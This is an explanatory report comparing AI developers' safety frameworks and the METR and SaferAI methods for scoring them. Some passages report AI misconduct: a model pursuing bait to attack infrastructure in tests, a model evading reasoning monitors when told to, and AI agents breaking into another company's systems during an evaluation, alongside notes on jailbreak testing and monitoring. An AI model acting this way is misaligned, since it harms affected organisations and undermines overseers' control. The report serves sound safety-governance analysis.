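# Comparing AI developers' safety frameworks to find gaps and unjustified outliers

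## What is a developer's safety framework, and why compare several?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, judge and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the best-known examples. They share the basic idea that models with more dangerous abilities need stronger protections. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, and California and the European Union have since made rules about them.

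Developers handle most everyday problems with AI under policies other than their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* lists four criteria for including a risk in a framework. The model must make the harm easier to cause than existing tools, such as search engines, do. The harm must be very large, meaning severe injury to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible way for it to happen, even if it is unlikely. Finally, it must be a harm that could happen so fast, or be so irreversible, that nobody could remedy it afterwards.

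Risks that pass this filter fall into categories of severe harm called risk domains. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common domains were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The lists otherwise differ. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation, NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination at scale, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, covered only biology and cybersecurity.

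### One risk, from scenario to decision

In September 2026 OpenAI published an unusually full account of how it applied its framework to one model, GPT-6 Astra, in cybersecurity.

The work starts with a threat scenario, which describes who could do what harm with the model and by what steps. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help bring it about. They can also begin with the model's abilities and work forward to the harm these could lead to. The Frontier Model Forum advises doing both. For Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two pathways. In one, malicious people use the model to attack well-defended systems. In the other, the model itself takes unauthorised actions that cause damage, without any malicious user.

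Next comes the capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protections. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must protect it before release. A model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent, and the protections must be in place while the company is still developing it. In cybersecurity a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

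- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

For biological weapons, developers more often define the threshold by uplift, which is the extra help a model gives someone towards a harmful goal compared with a stated baseline. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.

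Then the developer tests the model. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must write working attacks on known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Since the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had been made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Specialists also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Based on this evidence, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, which none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI could not decide from the scores alone, because the threshold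 contains words like "many" and "hardened" for which no benchmark has a pass mark.

A safeguard is any protection the framework calls for, and Astra's safeguards address the two pathways. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, added classifiers that screen for abuse, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In a test with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol 59%. To guard against misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning and actions. It also planted bait in a simulated environment to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Sol pursued the bait in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

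The last step is deciding whether to release the model or halt. This depends on how much risk remains once the safeguards are working, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a threshold separate from the model's capabilities. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Over the summer, after AI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September.

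OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors. One safeguard had therefore grown weaker while the capability it guards against grew stronger, but OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient overall. Outsiders have little to check that judgement against because OpenAI hasn't stated a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a developer says it will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity of harm.

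A developer can halt development or release even when its framework doesn't require it. Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it may pause development whenever it sees fit. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

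Besides this core, a framework has provisions on who oversees the company's compliance and how the company may amend the policy. METR found both in all twelve frameworks.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required protections. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in late 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024.

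That same month, the practice spread from three companies to the wider industry. At the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and developers, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to each publish a framework for severe risks. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of the frameworks, listed six signatories that had not published one: Mistral AI in France, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI in China, Inflection AI in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The remaining two signatories had published something else instead. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open-weight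 models (models anyone can download and run), are neither among the twelve companies with published frameworks nor among the signatories that had yet to publish one. Any comparison of frameworks therefore omits a good part of the frontier, and the scores don't show the omission because a company with no framework has no provisions to score.

### The documents in force in late 2026

Comparisons of safety frameworks go out of date quickly. METR's December 2025 survey used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies have since replaced those versions. The table lists the current version for the three developers with the longest record. For the other nine, it lists the document METR listed in December 2025, which the company may have revised since.

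| Developer | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | as listed December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | as listed December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | as listed December 2025 |
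| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | as listed December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | as listed December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | as listed December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | as listed December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | as listed December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | as listed December 2025 |

Anthropic's text has changed most. Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a complete rewrite and part of a wider loosening of commitments in 2025 and 2026. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. For a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, the industry column recommends security at roughly level 4 (SL4) on a scale from the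 research institute RAND, a high standard of protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's own column promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models. Someone filling in a comparison table could find "SL4" in the document and wrongly record it as a commitment.

Google DeepMind's revision was smaller. It raised the security standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

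OpenAI has not changed the main text of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, but that text no longer covers all of the company's safety practices. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed to go beyond the current Preparedness Framework, and described new monitoring and isolation rules already in use. Someone who compared only the numbered frameworks would miss these rules.

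### What comparison is for

A framework is hard to judge on its own because there is no settled answer to how secure a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) should be, or how much help to a would-be poisoner is too much. Other frameworks give the reader something to compare it with.

The most practical use of comparing frameworks is to show that a protection is feasible. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Another developer can still say that this is too expensive or a poor use of money, but it can hardly say that it is impossible. However, a small company like Magic may not be able to afford what OpenAI can, and a protection that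 exists only in a written policy is much weaker evidence of feasibility than one in daily use.

Comparison also reveals peer gaps, which are protections that at least one developer's framework contains and another's lacks. In METR's survey, eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Amazon's and xAI's did not, although both had conditions for stopping a release. That gap matters for a model like Astra, which OpenAI considered dangerous while it was still in training.

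A shared gap is a protection that every framework lacks, so comparing the frameworks only with each other won't reveal it. Suppose no developer stated the highest yearly probability of catastrophe it would accept. A table comparing the frameworks would have a blank row for that item or, more likely, no such row, because nobody would have thought to add it. To notice the absence, the reader needs a standard from outside the frameworks, such as nuclear engineering practice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers usually express risk as numerical probabilities, whereas AI developers' estimates are mostly qualitative. It explains that nuclear engineers have long records of component failure to work from and AI developers do not. The lack of records is a fair reason for wide error bars, but a weaker reason for stating no limit at all.

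The last use of comparing frameworks is to expose thresholds that nobody has explained. For example, developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI measures a novice's extra help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A later baseline already includes capable chatbots, so the same model shows less uplift against it. None of the three definitions includes a reason for its baseline. Readers who compare all three will want to know why the baselines differ, but they would probably overlook the date if they read only one framework.

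A provision is an outlier if it is much stricter or looser than the corresponding provisions of other developers. Meta's threshold for stopping development may be one. As METR quotes it, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. OpenAI's Critical level for biology doesn't require uniqueness, only that the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If both are read literally, a model that could do this would reach OpenAI's level even if another tool could do the same, but it would stay below Meta's. Meta could argue that a model adds little danger if it offers only what people can already get elsewhere. Whether that defence is good enough depends on what else is available and how easily people can get it, which can't be determined from the wording of the two frameworks.

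## How is a set of frameworks turned into a comparison?

A reader can find a single gap or outlier by putting two passages side by side, but comparing twelve whole frameworks takes several steps. These are choosing the documents and criteria, extracting the passages relevant to each criterion, coding them (giving each a value such as "present" or "50%"), checking the coding, and combining the results.

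Three designs show how much these choices matter. METR's December 2025 survey recorded whether each of twelve frameworks contained nine common elements. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the same twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, making 780 judgements in total (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria with grades from A to F, but illustrated them only with hypothetical frameworks.

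METR found an element present in 89 of the 108 cells (82%) in its table. SaferAI's median score for the same twelve companies was 18%. Both results can be right because the two teams chose different criteria and coded them differently.

### Choosing the documents

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and model cards (reports that developers issue with new models). Stelling and colleagues used only the frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a model card may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how it searched its models for unforeseen harms, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies, which publish more.

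A drawback of this choice is that a developer gets no credit for good rules it keeps elsewhere, such as the monitoring and isolation rules that OpenAI described outside its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework may score below one with weak practices and a detailed framework, but they reply that their criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly.

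Even choosing which framework to score can require judgement. Anthropic had two after it published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. SaferAI scored the other, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, after the scoring had closed.

### Choosing the criteria

METR took its criteria from the frameworks themselves. In the first edition of its survey, in August 2024, it described what three early policies had in common. In the December 2025 edition, it looked for the same features in twelve policies.

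| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
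| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

A list like this is a good guide to what is normal in the industry, and it makes peer gaps easy to see. But it has no row for a shared gap, because METR listed only elements that several developers already had. For example, one of SaferAI's criteria is a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. All twelve companies scored 0% on it, but METR's table doesn't show this gap. METR does quote the European Union's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 for reference, but under the same nine headings, so they add no new rows.

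Stelling and colleagues instead used an external standard, a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues that adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. Their criteria fall into four dimensions:

- risk identification, which covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how each could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers the company's risk tolerance and the measurable thresholds that follow from it;
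- risk treatment, which covers safeguards and the evidence that they work;
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who may challenge the decision, and who checks.

Each criterion has a checklist. To do well on the basic criterion for risk tolerance, a company must state the most risk it will accept in each domain, for example as economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. Describing a scenario is enough to meet this criterion, but a separate one also requires a probability.

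Anyone who uses borrowed criteria assumes that a company which writes down a sound process is less likely to cause a disaster, and that what works in a reactor or an airliner also works for AI. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved by learning from accidents, but an AI disaster could be irreversible. They add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that a model might conceal what it can do. They conclude that AI developers may need to be more proactive than other industries. That is reasonable, but the same differences are also a reason to doubt that every borrowed method will transfer.

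Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark, to measure the distance between current frameworks and what other high-risk industries would consider standard. Developers could object that it is unfair to hold a practice that began in 2023 to standards that aviation took decades to build, and the researchers agree that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But regulators, investors and the public may expect frameworks to provide the same kind of assurance. Stelling and colleagues add that a framework combining the best provisions already in use would score 51%, so companies could do better now.

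This is a good defence of the criteria, but it affects how one should read the scores. Anthropic's 34% is the highest of the twelve scores, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic failed a standard another company has met. The field's youth also excuses some gaps better than others. A company can set up a risk committee without any new science, whereas nobody yet has a proven way to show that a highly capable model won't escape control.

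Alaga and colleagues chose seven criteria closer to what a reader wants to know. Two of them, credibility and robustness, concern effectiveness. A framework is credible if it would keep risk acceptable when the company follows it, and robust if it would still do so even if some of the company's tests or threat models were wrong. Three concern adherence: whether the commitments are feasible, whether staff are likely to comply, and whether the people responsible have enough resources and independence. The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern what outsiders can verify. Graders assess the criteria using 21 indicators. Under robustness, for instance, they look for safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision.

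SaferAI's scores don't measure credibility. Stelling and colleagues note, as a limit of the study, that a company could score well by defining its thresholds clearly, even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could also earn credit for hiring an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. SaferAI's method also differs from the 2024 rubric on feasibility. Graders using the rubric would mark down a promise that the company is unlikely to be able to keep, but under SaferAI's method a firm promise scores well either way.

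The rubric's questions are much harder to answer. Alaga and colleagues admit that concepts like robustness are difficult to measure objectively, so graders may disagree, and that few people have the expertise to grade credibly. They also expect that their list leaves out things that matter. Because the rubric contains no sample commitments, a company with a poor grade would learn what to improve but not how.

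### Extracting and coding the passages

METR quotes the passages it relies on, usually with page numbers. SaferAI gives quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for each of its 780 judgements, more than 100,000 words in all. Readers need this material because it is often debatable whether a sentence supports the judgement based on it.

METR doesn't include Magic among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. Yet under another heading it quotes Magic's statement that safeguards "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use" if tests reveal dangerous abilities. A different coder could count that as a condition for halting deployment, which would bring the total to ten. METR does include NVIDIA among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but the passage it quotes mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary"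 without specifying when a pause would be necessary.

Presence coding, where the only options are "present" and "absent", has a larger weakness, which is that it doesn't distinguish a promise to act from a statement that a company may act. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event, and decided that it was warranted, "we may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than the company's basic level of protection.

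METR quotes both passages under accountability, an element that covers internal oversight, outside scrutiny and openness. Both companies also have other provisions of this kind, and METR marks the element as present for both, so its table doesn't show that Anthropic made a promise while xAI left itself free to decide.

Graded coding brings out the difference. Stelling and colleagues used a scale of seven values:

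| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The scoring scale has smaller steps at its ends because the team thought that telling absence from a bare mention took more precision than separating two middling provisions. Under another rule, "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". xAI scored 25% and Anthropic 90% on sharing information with governments and other companies, and the scorers attributed xAI's score partly to its use of "may".

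The word "may" explains only part of the 65-point difference, because Anthropic also specified more of what it would share and with whom, including AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Comparing xAI's framework with its previous version leaves fewer other differences to account for. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", and in August it changed this to "may notify". Stelling and colleagues report that this and similar changes lowered xAI's scores on information sharing, incident response and outside checks. Someone coding only for whether each version had a provision on notifying law enforcement would have recorded no change.

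The scorers object to "may", though a developer might defend it as sensible flexibility when nobody knows what the emergency will look like. They argue that a framework lets staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before the danger arrives. If the company only says what it may do, these groups can't predict its decision or show afterwards that it broke its word. The scorers accept that outside auditors could hold a company to account without firm public promises, and they give credit for that on some criteria.

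Graded coding also has a weakness, because one number covers both detail and firmness. xAI scored 50% on the criterion for incident procedures because its passage on imminent threats lists several specific steps, all of them hedged. A firm promise with little detail could plausibly score 50% as well. Scoring detail and firmness separately would fix this but would require twice as many judgements.

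The criteria also overlap. In another sentence, xAI says it may give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. SaferAI considered this sentence under several criteria and gave xAI 0% for outside verification of its safeguards, 10% for external audit and 25% for information sharing. A company can therefore change several scores by rewriting one sentence, and the 65 criteria provide fewer than 65 independent pieces of evidence.

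### Checking the coding

At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. When a company updated its framework during the study, the team rescored it and rechecked the others.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could still disagree, especially about whether to score a passage as "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%) addressed. Their review probably caught many errors, but it is a weaker check than having two people score everything separately. A reviewer who has seen the first score may be influenced by it, and the process doesn't show how often two independent scorers would agree. Some inconsistencies remain, such as G42's score for internal audit, which the paper gives as 25% in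 one place and 10% in another. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The team discloses this, and a sceptical reader can use its published reasoning to rescore G42.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three other ways to organise the grading. The first is a survey of independent experts, ideally more than twenty, that also reports how much their grades vary. The second is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades. The discussion exposes them to arguments they had missed, but they may defer to the most prominent participant. The third is an audit, in which graders see confidential documents and interview staff. Only an audit gives graders much evidence on whether a company has the people and money to keep its promises, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

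### Combining the results

METR reports only a count for each element, while SaferAI also calculates a single percentage for each company. On safeguards against misuse, for example, xAI scored 25% for describing them and 10% for evidence that they are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues weight these scores at 60% and 40%, so the combined score is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 19%. The team lets companies reach the same goal by different routes, so a higher score for outside verification would have replaced the 19%, but xAI scored 0% there.

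Misuse safeguards make up 35% of the safeguards score. xAI scored 19% on them and 0% on the other two parts, security against theft and protection against loss of control, so its safeguards score is 7%. Averaging that with its 3% for continued monitoring gives 5% for risk treatment. The four dimensions count equally, and xAI scored 22%, 21% and 16% on the other three, so its overall score is 16%.

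The weights reflect the team's view of what matters most, and they can leave an important promise with little effect on the overall score. Information sharing is a third of the transparency score, which is 5% of governance, which is a quarter of the total. If xAI replaced its "may notify" passage with commitments as good as Anthropic's and went from 25% to 90% on information sharing, its overall score would rise by about 0.3 percentage points.

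Equal weighting is also a choice, and here it determines which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% because of governance, where it scored 49% and OpenAI scored 35%. A reader who cares mainly about how companies find, measure and reduce risk would rank OpenAI first, because it leads by about 33% to 29% on the average of those three dimensions.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They list as weaknesses that their rubric doesn't weight its seven criteria and that neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart. They point out that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even with an A for everything else. For anyone who still wants a total, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead of adding them.

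Multiplying the category scores instead of averaging them makes it much harder for a strength to cancel out a weakness. Suppose one framework scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three categories and another scores 0.6 on each. The first has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60, but the lower product, 0.08 against 0.22. The suggested formula also puts a weight in front of each category, but these weights multiply every framework's total by the same factor, so they don't affect the ranking. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power.

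## Which protections does comparison show to be missing?

If a framework leaves out a whole risk domain, it also lacks the tests, thresholds and safeguards for that domain. In December 2025, METR listed the domains in each of the twelve frameworks, and the table below sorts that list into columns. "All" under weapons means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A dash means that the domain isn't on METR's list for that framework.

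| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| OpenAI | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | All | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment |
| Microsoft | All | Yes | Yes | – | Advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | All | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | – | Autonomous replication |
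| xAI | All | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| NVIDIA | All | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Meta | Biological, chemical | Yes | – | – | – |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | – | – | – |
| Naver | Biochemical | – | – | – | Yes |
| Cohere | – | Malware, insecure code | – | – | – |

This was the coverage at the end of 2025, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks.

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons, but only six cover nuclear and radiological ones. Six cover automated AI research, and two cover manipulation. Of the six omissions of AI research, Meta's matters most because SaferAI counts Meta among the five developers with the most capable models, and Meta could use a model that speeds up research to build a stronger one.

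An entry in the table doesn't guarantee much protection. Google DeepMind included misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), but called its thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no level of acceptable risk for them. A dash can also understate a framework's coverage. OpenAI's framework includes autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), although METR's summary lists neither.

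Unlike most companies, Cohere explains its omissions. It left out radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy and self-replication because it considers studies of how likely these are to cause real harm "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That was a fair description of much of the research, but weak studies leave the size of a risk uncertain and don't show that it is small. The argument became weaker for autonomy in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Cohere would have a better defence if it could show that its own models are too weak to act this way.

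OpenAI and Meta say they include a risk in their frameworks only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Neither company explains which of these tests the excluded risks fail. Requiring a risk to be measurable is also questionable, since a company could exclude a serious danger just because nobody has found a good way to measure it.

### Protections that only some companies have

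Companies also have gaps relative to their peers within the domains they cover and in how they make decisions. The next table uses SaferAI's scores for the 2025 frameworks, where 10% means a bare mention.

| Protection | Strongest provision | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (75%) | 8 |
| Risk committee of senior managers | G42's Frontier AI Governance Board (90%) | 10 |
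| Oversight by a board committee | OpenAI and Naver (90% each) | 9 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft (50%) | 9 |
| External audit | G42, every year (90%) | 7 |
| Schedule for repeating tests | Anthropic, by time and by computing power (100%) | 7 |
| Detailed security measures | Amazon, down to named encryption standards (90%) | 4 |
| Protected channel for staff to report violations | Anthropic and G42 (90% each) | 7 |

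Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 10% or less on seven of the eight criteria. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are large listed companies with board committees and internal auditors for their finances, so the low scores may only mean that the frameworks leave these arrangements out. But outsiders can't tell whether Meta's auditors ever review its AI risks.

Some of the strongest provisions come from companies that few people would consider safety leaders. Naver, for example, committed to repeating its tests every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. OpenAI scored 0% for test frequency but highest for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities.

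### The peer ceiling

SaferAI combines the best provisions into one figure, the peer ceiling. It is the score of an imaginary framework that matches the best company on every criterion:

peer ceiling = Σₖ wₖ × maxᵢ sᵢₖ

Here sᵢₖ is company i's score on criterion k, and wₖ is that criterion's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The formula multiplies the highest score any company achieved on each criterion by that criterion's weight, then adds up the results.

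Suppose there are three developers and three criteria:

| | Security (weight 0.5) | Outside audit (0.3) | Incident plan (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 46% |
| Developer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Developer C | 10% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 80% | 60% | 50% | 68% |

The ceiling is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 68%, which is 22 points above the best developer's score. Developer C has the worst framework but still contributes to the ceiling because it has the best incident plan.

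SaferAI's results for the twelve 2025 frameworks were:

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
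| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues give the overall ceiling as 54% in their results but 51% in their conclusion. The difference comes from the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation. The table lists it as 39%, and averaging it with the other three ceilings gives 54%. Replacing it with 28% gives 51%. OpenAI's own score on that dimension was 28%, so the ceiling could be 28% only if no company had beaten OpenAI on any criterion. Several companies did, including G42, which scored 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each capability level, compared with OpenAI's 10%. Applying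 the formula to the individual criteria confirms that the ceiling is 39%.

The 54% ceiling for risk treatment is slightly too low because the ceiling for continued monitoring omits the score for finding new risks after release, on which Meta got 63%. Including that score raises the risk treatment ceiling to about 57% and the overall ceiling by less than one point.

### How much the ceiling can bear

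Even without arithmetic errors, a ceiling made of maximum scores tends to be too high. Suppose all twelve frameworks should get the same score on some criterion, but the scorers make independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of the twelve scores would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the correct one. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the ceiling for that criterion would be about 16 points too high on average.

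Having 65 criteria doesn't solve this problem. Generous and harsh scores partly cancel out in one company's total, but the ceiling uses the highest score on each criterion, so it tends to include the generous ones. Adding more companies worsens the problem because another framework can raise the ceiling but never lower it.

Sixteen points is the worst case for errors of that size, because the bias shrinks when one company is clearly ahead. Calculating the exact correction would require knowing how much independent scorers would disagree. A rough check is to use the second-best score on each criterion instead of the best, which gives a ceiling of about 40% with SaferAI's published scores. That is still more than twice the median and above Anthropic's 34%, so the room for improvement doesn't depend on a few generous scores.

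Another objection is that some of the best provisions may have been easy to promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, only companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) earn the top score. Stelling and colleagues point out that the leaders might learn from these companies, but also that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to do what they have written. Leaving out all seven of these companies lowers the ceiling to about 49%. Most of it therefore comes from frontier developers, although the ceiling for governance falls by about 14 points.

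It is harder to know whether the best provisions would work together. The imaginary framework has Anthropic's risk officer and outside trust, G42's management committee, OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, NVIDIA's risk teams and Microsoft's internal audit. A large bank could staff them all, but Magic probably couldn't. Having more bodies also makes it easier to lose track of who decides. Naver's framework gave the final decision to its board or risk management committee, while Anthropic's gave it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a company can't copy both. It could copy OpenAI, whose leadership decides and whose board can reverse the decision.

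The ceiling is most useful as a list of provisions to consider one by one. As a single number, it shows that companies could write much better frameworks using existing material. How much safer the companies would become depends on whether they follow those frameworks.

### Practices that exist and practices that don't

The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest in governance, at 55 points, and smallest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these gaps have different causes. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies may not have adopted governance practices that are already available to them. Risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that nobody has invented. If they are right, copying existing practices would close much of the governance gap but only a little of the gap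 in risk analysis and evaluation.

The explanation for governance is convincing, though some companies may have the practices and not mention them. The explanation for risk analysis covers less than it first appears to, because with the corrected ceiling, a company at the median could more than double its score on that dimension by copying others. Companies could also add some of what the whole industry lacks without inventing anything. A company can ask the public or a regulator how much risk is acceptable, and it can state a limit before it has a reliable way to check that it is meeting it.

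Lack of knowledge is a better excuse for missing safeguards against loss of control. The median score for these safeguards was 6%, the lowest in risk treatment, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic committed to making "an affirmative case" for safety without explaining how it would do so. Google DeepMind described its work as research in progress. OpenAI listed what a safe model should be unable to do, but not the measures that would ensure this.

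### Gaps that every framework shared

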